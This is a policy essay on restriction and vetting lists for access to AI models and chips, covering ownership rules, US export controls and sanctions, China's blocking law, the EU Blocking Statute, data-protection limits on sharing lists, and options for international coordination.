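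Anthropic adopted its own ownership rule on 4 September 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The rule bars organisations subject to control from countries where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic said that Chinese companies had been using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere, and that Chinese law could compel those companies to share data or help the intelligence services.

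The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the ban also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" and conceded that some of the business would go to competitors. OpenAI and Google later supplied Singapore subsidiaries of large Chinese companies. The ban did not stop the accounts that Anthropic accused of distillation five months later, since a customer willing to give a false identity can also conceal its owners.

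A percentage threshold for ownership is easy to state but easy to avoid, because an owner can cut its stake to 49 percent and still appoint the managers. Anthropic's wording about control covers that case, but outsiders may find it hard to judge who has control or to check someone else's judgement.

### Naming companies or checking headquarters

US rules on advanced chips depend mainly on where the buyer's parent company is based. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that they need a licence to send such chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that this requirement dates from November 2023 and applies even if the buyer is in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Some exporters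 may have believed that the requirement lapsed when the bureau stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

A headquarters rule covers a subsidiary as soon as it is registered. Officials don't have to find the subsidiary, gather evidence or win a committee vote first. Apex, the Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that was added to the Entity List in November, should already have needed a licence for advanced chips, so its listing mattered mainly for ordinary goods.

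The disadvantage is that the rule treats every company from a country alike. A Chinese cancer hospital needs the same licence as a weapons laboratory, and it cannot argue that officials have the facts wrong, because the rule depends only on where it is based. The rule also misses a Malaysian-owned trading company that quietly resells chips to China. Officials still have to list that company by name or restrict all of Malaysia.

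The November rule also restricts whole countries, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying customers with American headquarters. This should catch more intermediaries, but it adds paperwork and delay for honest buyers in those countries. The combination is probably justified for chips, since a large shipment is valuable and hard to recover, but it would be much too broad for access to ordinary chatbots.

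### How evaders get around a list

Most evasion works by changing whatever the screening company checks. A restricted actor can change its name to defeat name matching, or use an overseas subsidiary to pass a location check. It can also have an intermediary place the order in the intermediary's own name, or use a resold account to hide from the model provider. Combining information from several sources makes all of these methods harder, because a renamed company may still have the same owners and a resold account may still send the same pattern of requests.

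People also evade controls on physical goods. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before it was caught.

Technical controls help most against ordinary users. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a state-backed organisation running the model itself. These are one researcher's ratings, although a second person independently checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

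Gomes argues that restrictions can make things worse by moving AI use from cloud services, which can keep records, to private computers and foreign providers, which may not. His evidence includes a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is a reason to expect evasion, but employees ignoring an office policy are weak evidence of how a listed company would behave. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, which people can run without anyone's permission.

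### What a listing can do about open weights

A developer can switch off a user's account on a closed model but cannot cut off a user of an open-weight model, who has a complete copy of the file. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of these models on a home computer, without contacting the developer or a cloud company. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 percent of them obey an order to delete it, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can upload it again.

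Safeguards inside a model offer little protection once it is public. Gomes cites researchers who removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples. Controls outside the model last longer, since a cloud company can still refuse to run it.

A listing can therefore still make a model less convenient and less widely used:

- **Hosting.** A repository can remove its copy and block new uploads that it recognizes, although altered versions are harder to identify. Cloud companies can stop offering the model as a service.
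- **Procurement.** Governments can refuse products that contain the model.
- **Updates.** Users may lose easy access to new versions and fixes. Old weights don't stop working, but they fall behind newer models and keep any flaws their developer later corrects.
- **Support.** Sanctions can forbid contracts for technical help or custom training.

These measures work best on companies that care about security, reliability and legal risk, and do little against someone who needs the model for a single attack. If the main worry is misuse, the decision whether to release the weights matters most, because listing the model afterwards is too late.

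### How Entity Listing affected Chinese companies

Listing appears to make companies smaller. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used financial records of public and private companies from 2012 to 2024 to compare how listed companies changed after listing with how other companies changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so on average the companies stayed in business.

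The researchers could not see whether listed companies set up new related firms. A company that moved half its sales to an unlisted affiliate would look in the data as though it had lost them. Some of the apparent losses may therefore be evasion, and the 58 percent figure could overstate the damage to a corporate group.

Evidence on access to suppliers also suggests that companies adapt. Albertson and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found that affected American suppliers stopped exporting to Chinese customers in general, including unlisted ones. Chinese companies offset the loss by finding new suppliers in China and other countries. The controls wiped out $130 billion of the American companies' market value, according to a New York Federal Reserve estimate cited in CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*.

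Studies of innovation disagree even about the direction of the effect:

- Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that sanctions reduced the number and quality of targeted companies' patents, mainly because they collaborated less with American inventors. Companies that already had many patents suffered less.
- Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones and found that controls stimulated innovation.
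- *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found more patent applications and research spending among companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, especially those facing strong competition.
- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that manufacturers' research intensity rose by 16.58 percent the year after listing, partly because of government subsidies.
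- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, also matched companies, using data from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in research spending or intensity.

Some of these results may be compatible. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise while research spending falls, if revenue falls faster. If a company's revenue fell by 58 percent and its research intensity rose by 16.58 percent, its research spending would have fallen by about half (0.42 × 1.1658 ≈ 0.49). The two figures come from different samples, so this is only an illustration.

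Patent counts are hard to interpret too. Subsidies can encourage companies to file patents of little value, and publicly traded companies may fund research more easily than private ones. The fall in revenue is better evidence than any of the claims about innovation. None of these studies measures whether listing a developer delays or weakens its next model, which is the effect that matters most for AI.

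### Vetted access

An allowlist removes much of the need to track new names, because a renamed company has to apply again. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms and required applications for one of them. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

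Requiring people to apply for access to Mythos puts the burden of proof on them. The developer can refuse anyone whose application doesn't convince it, whereas it needs a reason to suspect someone before adding them to a denylist. This is reasonable for a model that could help with serious attacks, since the developer may be unable to undo the harm from a mistake.

US chip rules have a similar allowlist of approved chip designers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has kept since January 2025. If a factory makes certain advanced chips for a designer that is neither approved nor otherwise authorized, the rules presume that the chips are for data centres and need a licence, unless the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gave factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

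Legitimate newcomers lose the most. Two graduates starting a security company may lack the audited accounts, security department and record of past work that a large bank can show, although they might find a flaw that the bank would miss. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its earlier programme giving defenders access to Mythos, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but this still leaves out many security researchers.

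Suppose 1,000 organisations apply to join an allowlist and five are malicious. If vetting stops four of the five and turns away 20 percent of the honest applicants, it excludes 199 honest organisations, about 50 for each malicious one stopped. The harm to them is moderate if they can still use Fable for most of their work, and much greater if their work is exactly what Fable's safeguards block. An allowlist also gives evaders a reason to steal or rent an approved organisation's account, so the developer still has to monitor how approved customers use the model.

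Developers could admit more newcomers by offering closely monitored trial access to a narrow set of tasks when a university or established company vouches for the applicant. Like listed parties, applicants also need a decision by a deadline, with reasons.

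## When countries' lists conflict

A company that works in one country can follow that country's lists and ignore the rest. A developer or cloud provider with customers in many countries can face three kinds of conflict:

- **One country lists what another permits.** An American cloud company may have to refuse a customer that its European competitors can lawfully serve.
- **One country forbids compliance with another's list.** Since May 2026, companies in China may not obey US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries.
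- **One country's privacy or equality law forbids what another's list needs.** In 2008 Bell Helicopter's Canadian company settled a discrimination complaint from a Haitian-born trainee whom it had turned away because of US rules on military technology.

If one country merely permits what another restricts, a company can obey the stricter country and lose some business. This doesn't work when obeying one country is illegal in the other.

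### How US controls reach abroad

US export rules still apply to American-made goods after they leave the United States. If a German firm resells an American-made server to a company on the Entity List, the firm may need a US licence even though neither party is American. The rules also cover many foreign products if more than 25 percent of their value comes from American parts and software that would themselves need a licence for the destination. A $200,000 server assembled in Taiwan would exceed this limit with $60,000 of such content, but not with $40,000. The limit is lower for some destinations and products, and for others any amount of such content is enough. Foreign direct product rules can also cover a server below the limit if its chips were made with American technology or machines, as nearly all advanced chips are.

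Sanctions reach abroad mainly through the dollar, because foreign banks usually settle dollar payments through American banks. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes how this affected Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company that is not under sanctions. In July 2023 Haiyue tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American banks, but the banks never completed the transfers. The Treasury put the trader on the SDN list seven months later, and the banks then told Haiyue that the money was frozen or had been released to the Treasury.

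Secondary sanctions go further by threatening foreign companies with penalties even for dealings that involve no American goods, people or dollars. A European data centre that served a listed Iranian bank could lose access to the American market.

These powers work much better on chips than on Chinese open-weight models, which a company in Brazil can download without paying anyone or receiving anything American.

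### The exchange of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese technology companies to the 1260H list. China responded two weeks later with measures against 56 US entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* explains that the commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use goods to ten companies, including the drone maker Red Cat and the mining company USA Rare Earth. The finance ministry barred government purchases of products from 46 others, including Shield AI, which develops autonomous military aircraft, and parts of Lockheed Martin.

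Washington named some of China's largest consumer technology companies, while Beijing mostly named defence firms that already did little business with China. The main exceptions on Beijing's list are rare earth companies, which are trying to reduce the West's dependence on Chinese supplies. Beijing's procurement ban exempts US-funded companies operating in China. Arnold & Porter think Beijing may have wanted to avoid a serious escalation.

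China's export measure also forbids anyone in any country to supply the ten companies with dual-use items of Chinese origin. A Japanese distributor holding Chinese-made drone motors would therefore break Chinese law by selling them to Red Cat. China's export controls now work in much the same way as the extraterritorial US controls that Beijing objects to.

### What China's blocking rules require

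A blocking law forbids people in one country to comply with another country's restrictions. China has had one since January 2021 but first used it on 2 May 2026, when the commerce ministry ordered that nobody recognize, enforce or observe the US sanctions on the five refineries. The Treasury had accused them of buying Iranian oil. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) translates the order and explains the procedure:

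1. A Chinese company that can no longer do normal business with a third country because of a foreign law must report this to the ministry within 30 days.
2. Officials assess whether the foreign law improperly reaches outside its own territory.
3. If so, the ministry can forbid compliance.
4. A company caught between the two laws can ask for an exemption, and the ministry should normally answer within 30 days.
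5. A Chinese company that loses money because someone obeyed the foreign law can sue for compensation.

The order binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies regardless of the companies' global compliance policies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

The broader Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against them, even if the ministry has issued no order. Haiyue relied partly on the principles behind this law when it sued the two banks' Chinese subsidiaries in February and March 2026. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai have accepted the cases but not yet decided them. If Haiyue wins, an American bank could have to freeze a payment under US law and then repay the same sum in China.

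Chinese regulations from April 2026 added a list of "malicious entities", meaning foreign organisations or people that promote or carry out measures Beijing considers improper. Penalties can include asset freezes and limits on trade or data exports, and White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* notes that they can extend to companies the listed entity owns or controls. In May the justice ministry used the regulations to forbid cooperation with an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, although the EU had only asked for information and the case did not involve sanctions.

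Before it acts on an American listing, a foreign AI company with a Chinese subsidiary therefore has to check whether a blocking order covers the listing, whether its Chinese subsidiary would be the one refusing service, and whether an American request for evidence covers records kept in China. Beijing has not yet issued a blocking order about AI, but Morrison Foerster names AI among the sensitive sectors in which Chinese regulators are likely to act.

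A developer without Chinese operations has much less to lose. Anthropic, for example, does not offer its products in China. Its refusal to serve Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere is its own policy, so the blocking rules do not easily apply to it. China could still put Anthropic on the Unreliable Entity List, which covers foreign companies that discriminate against Chinese ones without a commercial reason.

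The European Chamber of Commerce in China has criticized the April regulations for their "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", according to the South China Morning Post's *How China reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure*. The vagueness may help Beijing, because a company that can't tell what is forbidden may keep serving a Chinese customer to be safe. American sanctions deter foreign banks in a similar way.

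### The EU Blocking Statute and Bank Melli

The EU adopted its own blocking law in 1996, in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids Europeans to comply with the US laws listed in its annex. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

The leading case concerns Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany. It bought phone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland and always paid on time. The United States restored secondary sanctions on Iran on 5 November 2018, and Bank Melli was on the SDN list. Eleven days later, Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts with immediate effect, along with those of at least four other listed companies with links to Iran. After a court ordered it to observe the notice periods, Telekom cancelled again, without giving a reason. Telekom's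 parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

*Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021) concerned whether Telekom had broken the blocking law. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law's ban on complying with American sanctions applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything, because the threat of penalties alone can make the sanctions effective.

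The court also held that a company may end a contract with a listed party without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with the American law, it has to prove that it had another reason. Otherwise, the customer would have to prove the company's motive, which would take internal documents it could hardly ever obtain.

Finally, a German court could cancel the termination only if doing so did not harm Telekom disproportionately. The court had to weigh the aims of the blocking law against how likely Telekom was to lose money in the United States and how much it might lose. It could also consider that Telekom had apparently never asked the Commission for an exemption.

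This balance helps companies caught between two governments, but it weakens the statute. Companies with the most American business, such as large banks and telecoms groups, have the best excuse for obeying the US government, and their refusals do the most damage to a listed customer. A small Bavarian supplier with no American customers would have to keep serving the bank, but losing that supplier would hurt the bank less than losing its phone network.

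A later German case shows that the threat of secondary sanctions must be real when a company acts on it. Clearstream, a securities depository, froze about €10.5 million of an Iranian bank's securities in 2019. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU Blocking Statute in light of the German Federal Court*, Germany's highest civil court ruled in March 2025 that the danger of secondary sanctions can justify such a freeze in principle. It did not justify this one, because those sanctions took effect only in October 2020, months after Clearstream refused to let the bank sell the securities.

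Penalties also vary by country. *US secondary sanctions*, from In Principle, notes that only a few EU countries punish violations. Germany can impose fines of up to €500,000, which a company with billions in American sales might accept as a cost.

For AI, the statute's most important limit is its annex, which omits the US export rules behind the Entity List. A European cloud company can therefore obey an Entity List entry without breaking the statute. If Congress passed the BLADE Act, the Commission could add it to the annex, but until the Commission did so, Europeans would be free to comply with the act's asset freezes.

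### What EU data-protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to data about people, not companies. A developer can share the name of a company suspected of distillation without the GDPR applying, but an email address, a director's name and often an IP address are personal data.

Developers can usually share such data if they have a legitimate interest, need the data for it, and the interest outweighs the effect on the person. The regulation's preamble names fraud prevention and network security as possible legitimate interests. Developers could fairly easily defend sharing a warning with a payment pattern and two account identifiers, but not a file with a researcher's employment history, private messages and every prompt.

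Article 10 is stricter about data on criminal offences. Companies may process it only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law specifically allows it. An entry accusing someone of using stolen credit cards could fall under this article, while one saying that the person broke a developer's terms on training probably would not. Developers may therefore find the more serious accusation harder to share, though a good list needs it to be easier.

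Dutch banks and insurers get around this by sharing fraud warnings under a protocol approved by the Dutch data-protection authority. A bank checking an applicant sees only whether there is a match, and its security department then asks the institution that made the entry for details. The evidence must amount to more than a reasonable suspicion, the bank must consider the consequences for the person, and entries last no more than eight years. AI developers could seek approval for a similar system, but they would probably need it in each country separately.

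Automatic refusals are another risk. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling could also apply to a shared risk score for AI users if developers refused everyone above a certain score. Human review would reduce this risk as well as false positives.

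Sending entries outside the EU requires a further legal basis. This is easier to establish for transfers to the United States, which has a data-transfer agreement with the EU, than for transfers to China. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because staff in China could access European users' data. A list shared by American, European and Chinese developers would have to keep most personal data in the region where it was collected. Hashing the entries would not automatically solve this, because a developer that finds a match can connect the hash to its own customer.

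### Why countries restricted DeepSeek

Governments with similar worries about China restricted DeepSeek on different legal grounds, so their restrictions cover different things.

| Country | Ground | Action in 2025 | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Privacy | The data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Complying with EU data-protection law |
| South Korea | Privacy | DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the regulator's urging | Better privacy terms; downloads resumed in April 2025 |
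| Germany | Privacy | Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Adequate protection for data sent to China |
| Australia | Government security | The government told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products | A new security assessment |
| Taiwan | Government security | The digital ministry told agencies and critical infrastructure not to use it | A new security assessment |
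| United States | Government security | Congress ordered its removal from Pentagon systems | A change in the law, or a waiver for a particular use |

If a French hospital runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers, no patient data reaches China, so the main privacy objection disappears. An American defence contractor that did the same for Pentagon work would still break US law, because the ban depends on who developed the model. An Australian shop could use the app freely, since Australia restricted only government use.

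Countries also act against AI services because of the content of their answers. Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers might be false, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings. The Global Network Initiative notes that Russia, Turkey and China block some AI services entirely, for reasons that include controlling information. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some answers from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, after it generated insults about President Erdoğan.

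A shared entry that recorded only "DeepSeek: restricted in six countries" would mislead readers by making six limited decisions look like agreement that the model is dangerous. An entry should state the legal ground for each restriction, the product and users it covers, and whether it is still in force. South Korea's suspension, for example, lasted about ten weeks, and anyone who copied it without an expiry date might still be refusing the app.

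### One customer in three countries

Suppose a Chinese robot maker rents computing power in Virginia, Frankfurt and Shanghai from an American cloud company, under one contract and paying in dollars. The United States then lists the robot maker, but no other government does.

If Washington used only the 1260H list, the cloud company could keep serving the robot maker everywhere. If the robot maker were on the Entity List, the cloud company would need a licence to send it American hardware. The cloud company could probably still rent it modest amounts of computing power, but would have to stay within the limit on advanced chips in data centres abroad.

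An SDN listing causes the real conflict. In this example, the cloud company runs its Frankfurt and Shanghai operations through separate local companies, and the listing carries no secondary sanctions.

| Location | Under US law | Under local law | Can it obey both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Must stop service and freeze the customer's property | No conflicting duty | Yes, but the customer could sue the group in China |
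| Frankfurt | May usually continue without American staff, systems or dollars | May continue, or end the contract under its terms | Yes |
| Shanghai | Same as Frankfurt | Must ignore the listing if China issues a blocking order, unless exempted | Only if it operates separately |

The group would first have to replace the single contract with local ones, payable in euros and yuan. Local managers would have to decide whether to continue, because American executives are not allowed to approve or assist business they could not lawfully do themselves. Local engineers would also have to run the service without help from the United States. A large company could do this, since Amazon and Microsoft already offer cloud services in China through Chinese operators, but a start-up with one engineering team and one billing system could not.

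Separation would not resolve every conflict, because US sanctions under the Iran and Cuba programmes also bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. If Washington had listed the robot maker for dealings with Iran, the Shanghai company might have to refuse it under US law and serve it under Chinese law. The Frankfurt company could face the same problem as Telekom, and should ask the Commission for an exemption before it refuses. Secondary sanctions would threaten both local companies however carefully the group had separated them.

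Records can be harder to separate by country than services. If American investigators ask the parent for the robot maker's usage records stored in Shanghai, US law may require the parent to produce any it controls. China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. The safest arrangement is for the parent to have no access to those records, but then it can't check them for misuse.

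### Objections to lists as tools of rivalry

China's general position is that sanctions need United Nations authorization. *China opposes 'secondary sanctions,' urges US to maintain stable trade ties* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry repeated this in September, after a new US law authorized tariffs of up to 100 percent on some countries that buy Russian oil or gas. In November the ministry also protested US sanctions on two Chinese companies over Cuba, according to *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms* (Global Times, 2026).

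Requiring UN authorization would give a list wide legitimacy, but the United States and China could each use their Security Council veto to protect their own AI companies. The list would probably contain only actors that neither cared about. China also imposed its June measures without UN authorization. Still, the complaint about politics is serious after Washington's delay in listing DeepSeek.

Countries without a leading AI developer have a different objection. They would suffer the effects of a list drawn up in Washington or Beijing but have little influence over its entries. For example, a Malaysian data centre might lose Chinese customers because of an American rule, then lose access to Chinese components when Beijing retaliates.

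Companies can be caught in the same way. In September 2025, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, which is on the US Entity List. Within days, China barred exports of some Nexperia components, which worried European carmakers. Wingtech is now suing Nexperia in China for about $1.2 billion.

### Ways to coordinate

A **narrow common core** would list only actors that almost every government already wants to stop. Since 2004, the UN Security Council has required all countries to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A shared list of people seeking AI help with such weapons would build on that agreement. A list of actors accused of distillation would have no similar agreement behind it, because China denies the accusations.

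Existing rules also suggest that the core should describe conduct rather than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in places without a leading developer, including the EU. The prohibitions it found concerned what someone does with an AI system almost four times as often as what the system can do. But only 22 percent of the provisions in the study were in binding law, so even if countries' rules agree, refusals might not follow.

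The voting rule would greatly affect which entries are approved. If ten governments each independently had a 90 percent chance of approving a well-supported entry, all ten would approve it only 35 percent of the time, but at least eight would approve it 93 percent of the time. Requiring eight votes would prevent one government from blocking an entry to protect its friends, although the outvoted governments might then refuse to apply the entry.

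**Mutual recognition** suits countries with similar standards of proof and rights of appeal. Canada, for example, would not have to repeat an investigation that Britain had done well. But recognition should not be automatic, because a government still needs enough evidence to defend the entry in its own courts, as Yassin Kadi's case against the EU showed.

**Sharing evidence and leaving each decision to national authorities** is more promising. Interpol, the police organisation with 196 member countries, works this way. A country can request a Red Notice on a wanted person, Interpol checks the request against its rules, and each member decides whether the notice justifies an arrest. Governments have still used notices against political opponents, which is why Interpol strengthened its checks and has a separate body for complaints. A similar system for AI could let Japan act on evidence that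 Brazil found too weak. It would leave gaps, but one country's error would not automatically spread to the others.

Under a rule of **consultation before undercutting**, a government or developer would have to consult whoever refused a customer before serving that customer itself. Australia Group members already do this for biological and chemical exports. For AI, the rule would suit a few high-risk services, such as advanced help with virus design, where waiting a day does little harm, but not ordinary chatbot accounts. Governments should run the consultations, because competing developers that consulted each other about customers could break antitrust law.

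A neutral secretariat could keep the entries, record the legal ground and expiry date of each country's restrictions, and send out corrections. It should not decide whom to restrict, because governments would then fight over its staff and funding instead of the evidence. Even without that power, it would need protection from a host government that wanted to read its files, perhaps through split cryptographic keys like those SecureDNA uses.

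The secretariat would also depend on what members were willing to send. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House analysis which concludes that rivalry, weak institutions and companies' control of data about their models block meaningful global coordination. The analysis expects coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps in their own laws before then. For restriction lists, this could mean adopting a common format for entries, a right of reply and a legal basis for sharing evidence, none of which would require a country to accept names listed by the United States or China.
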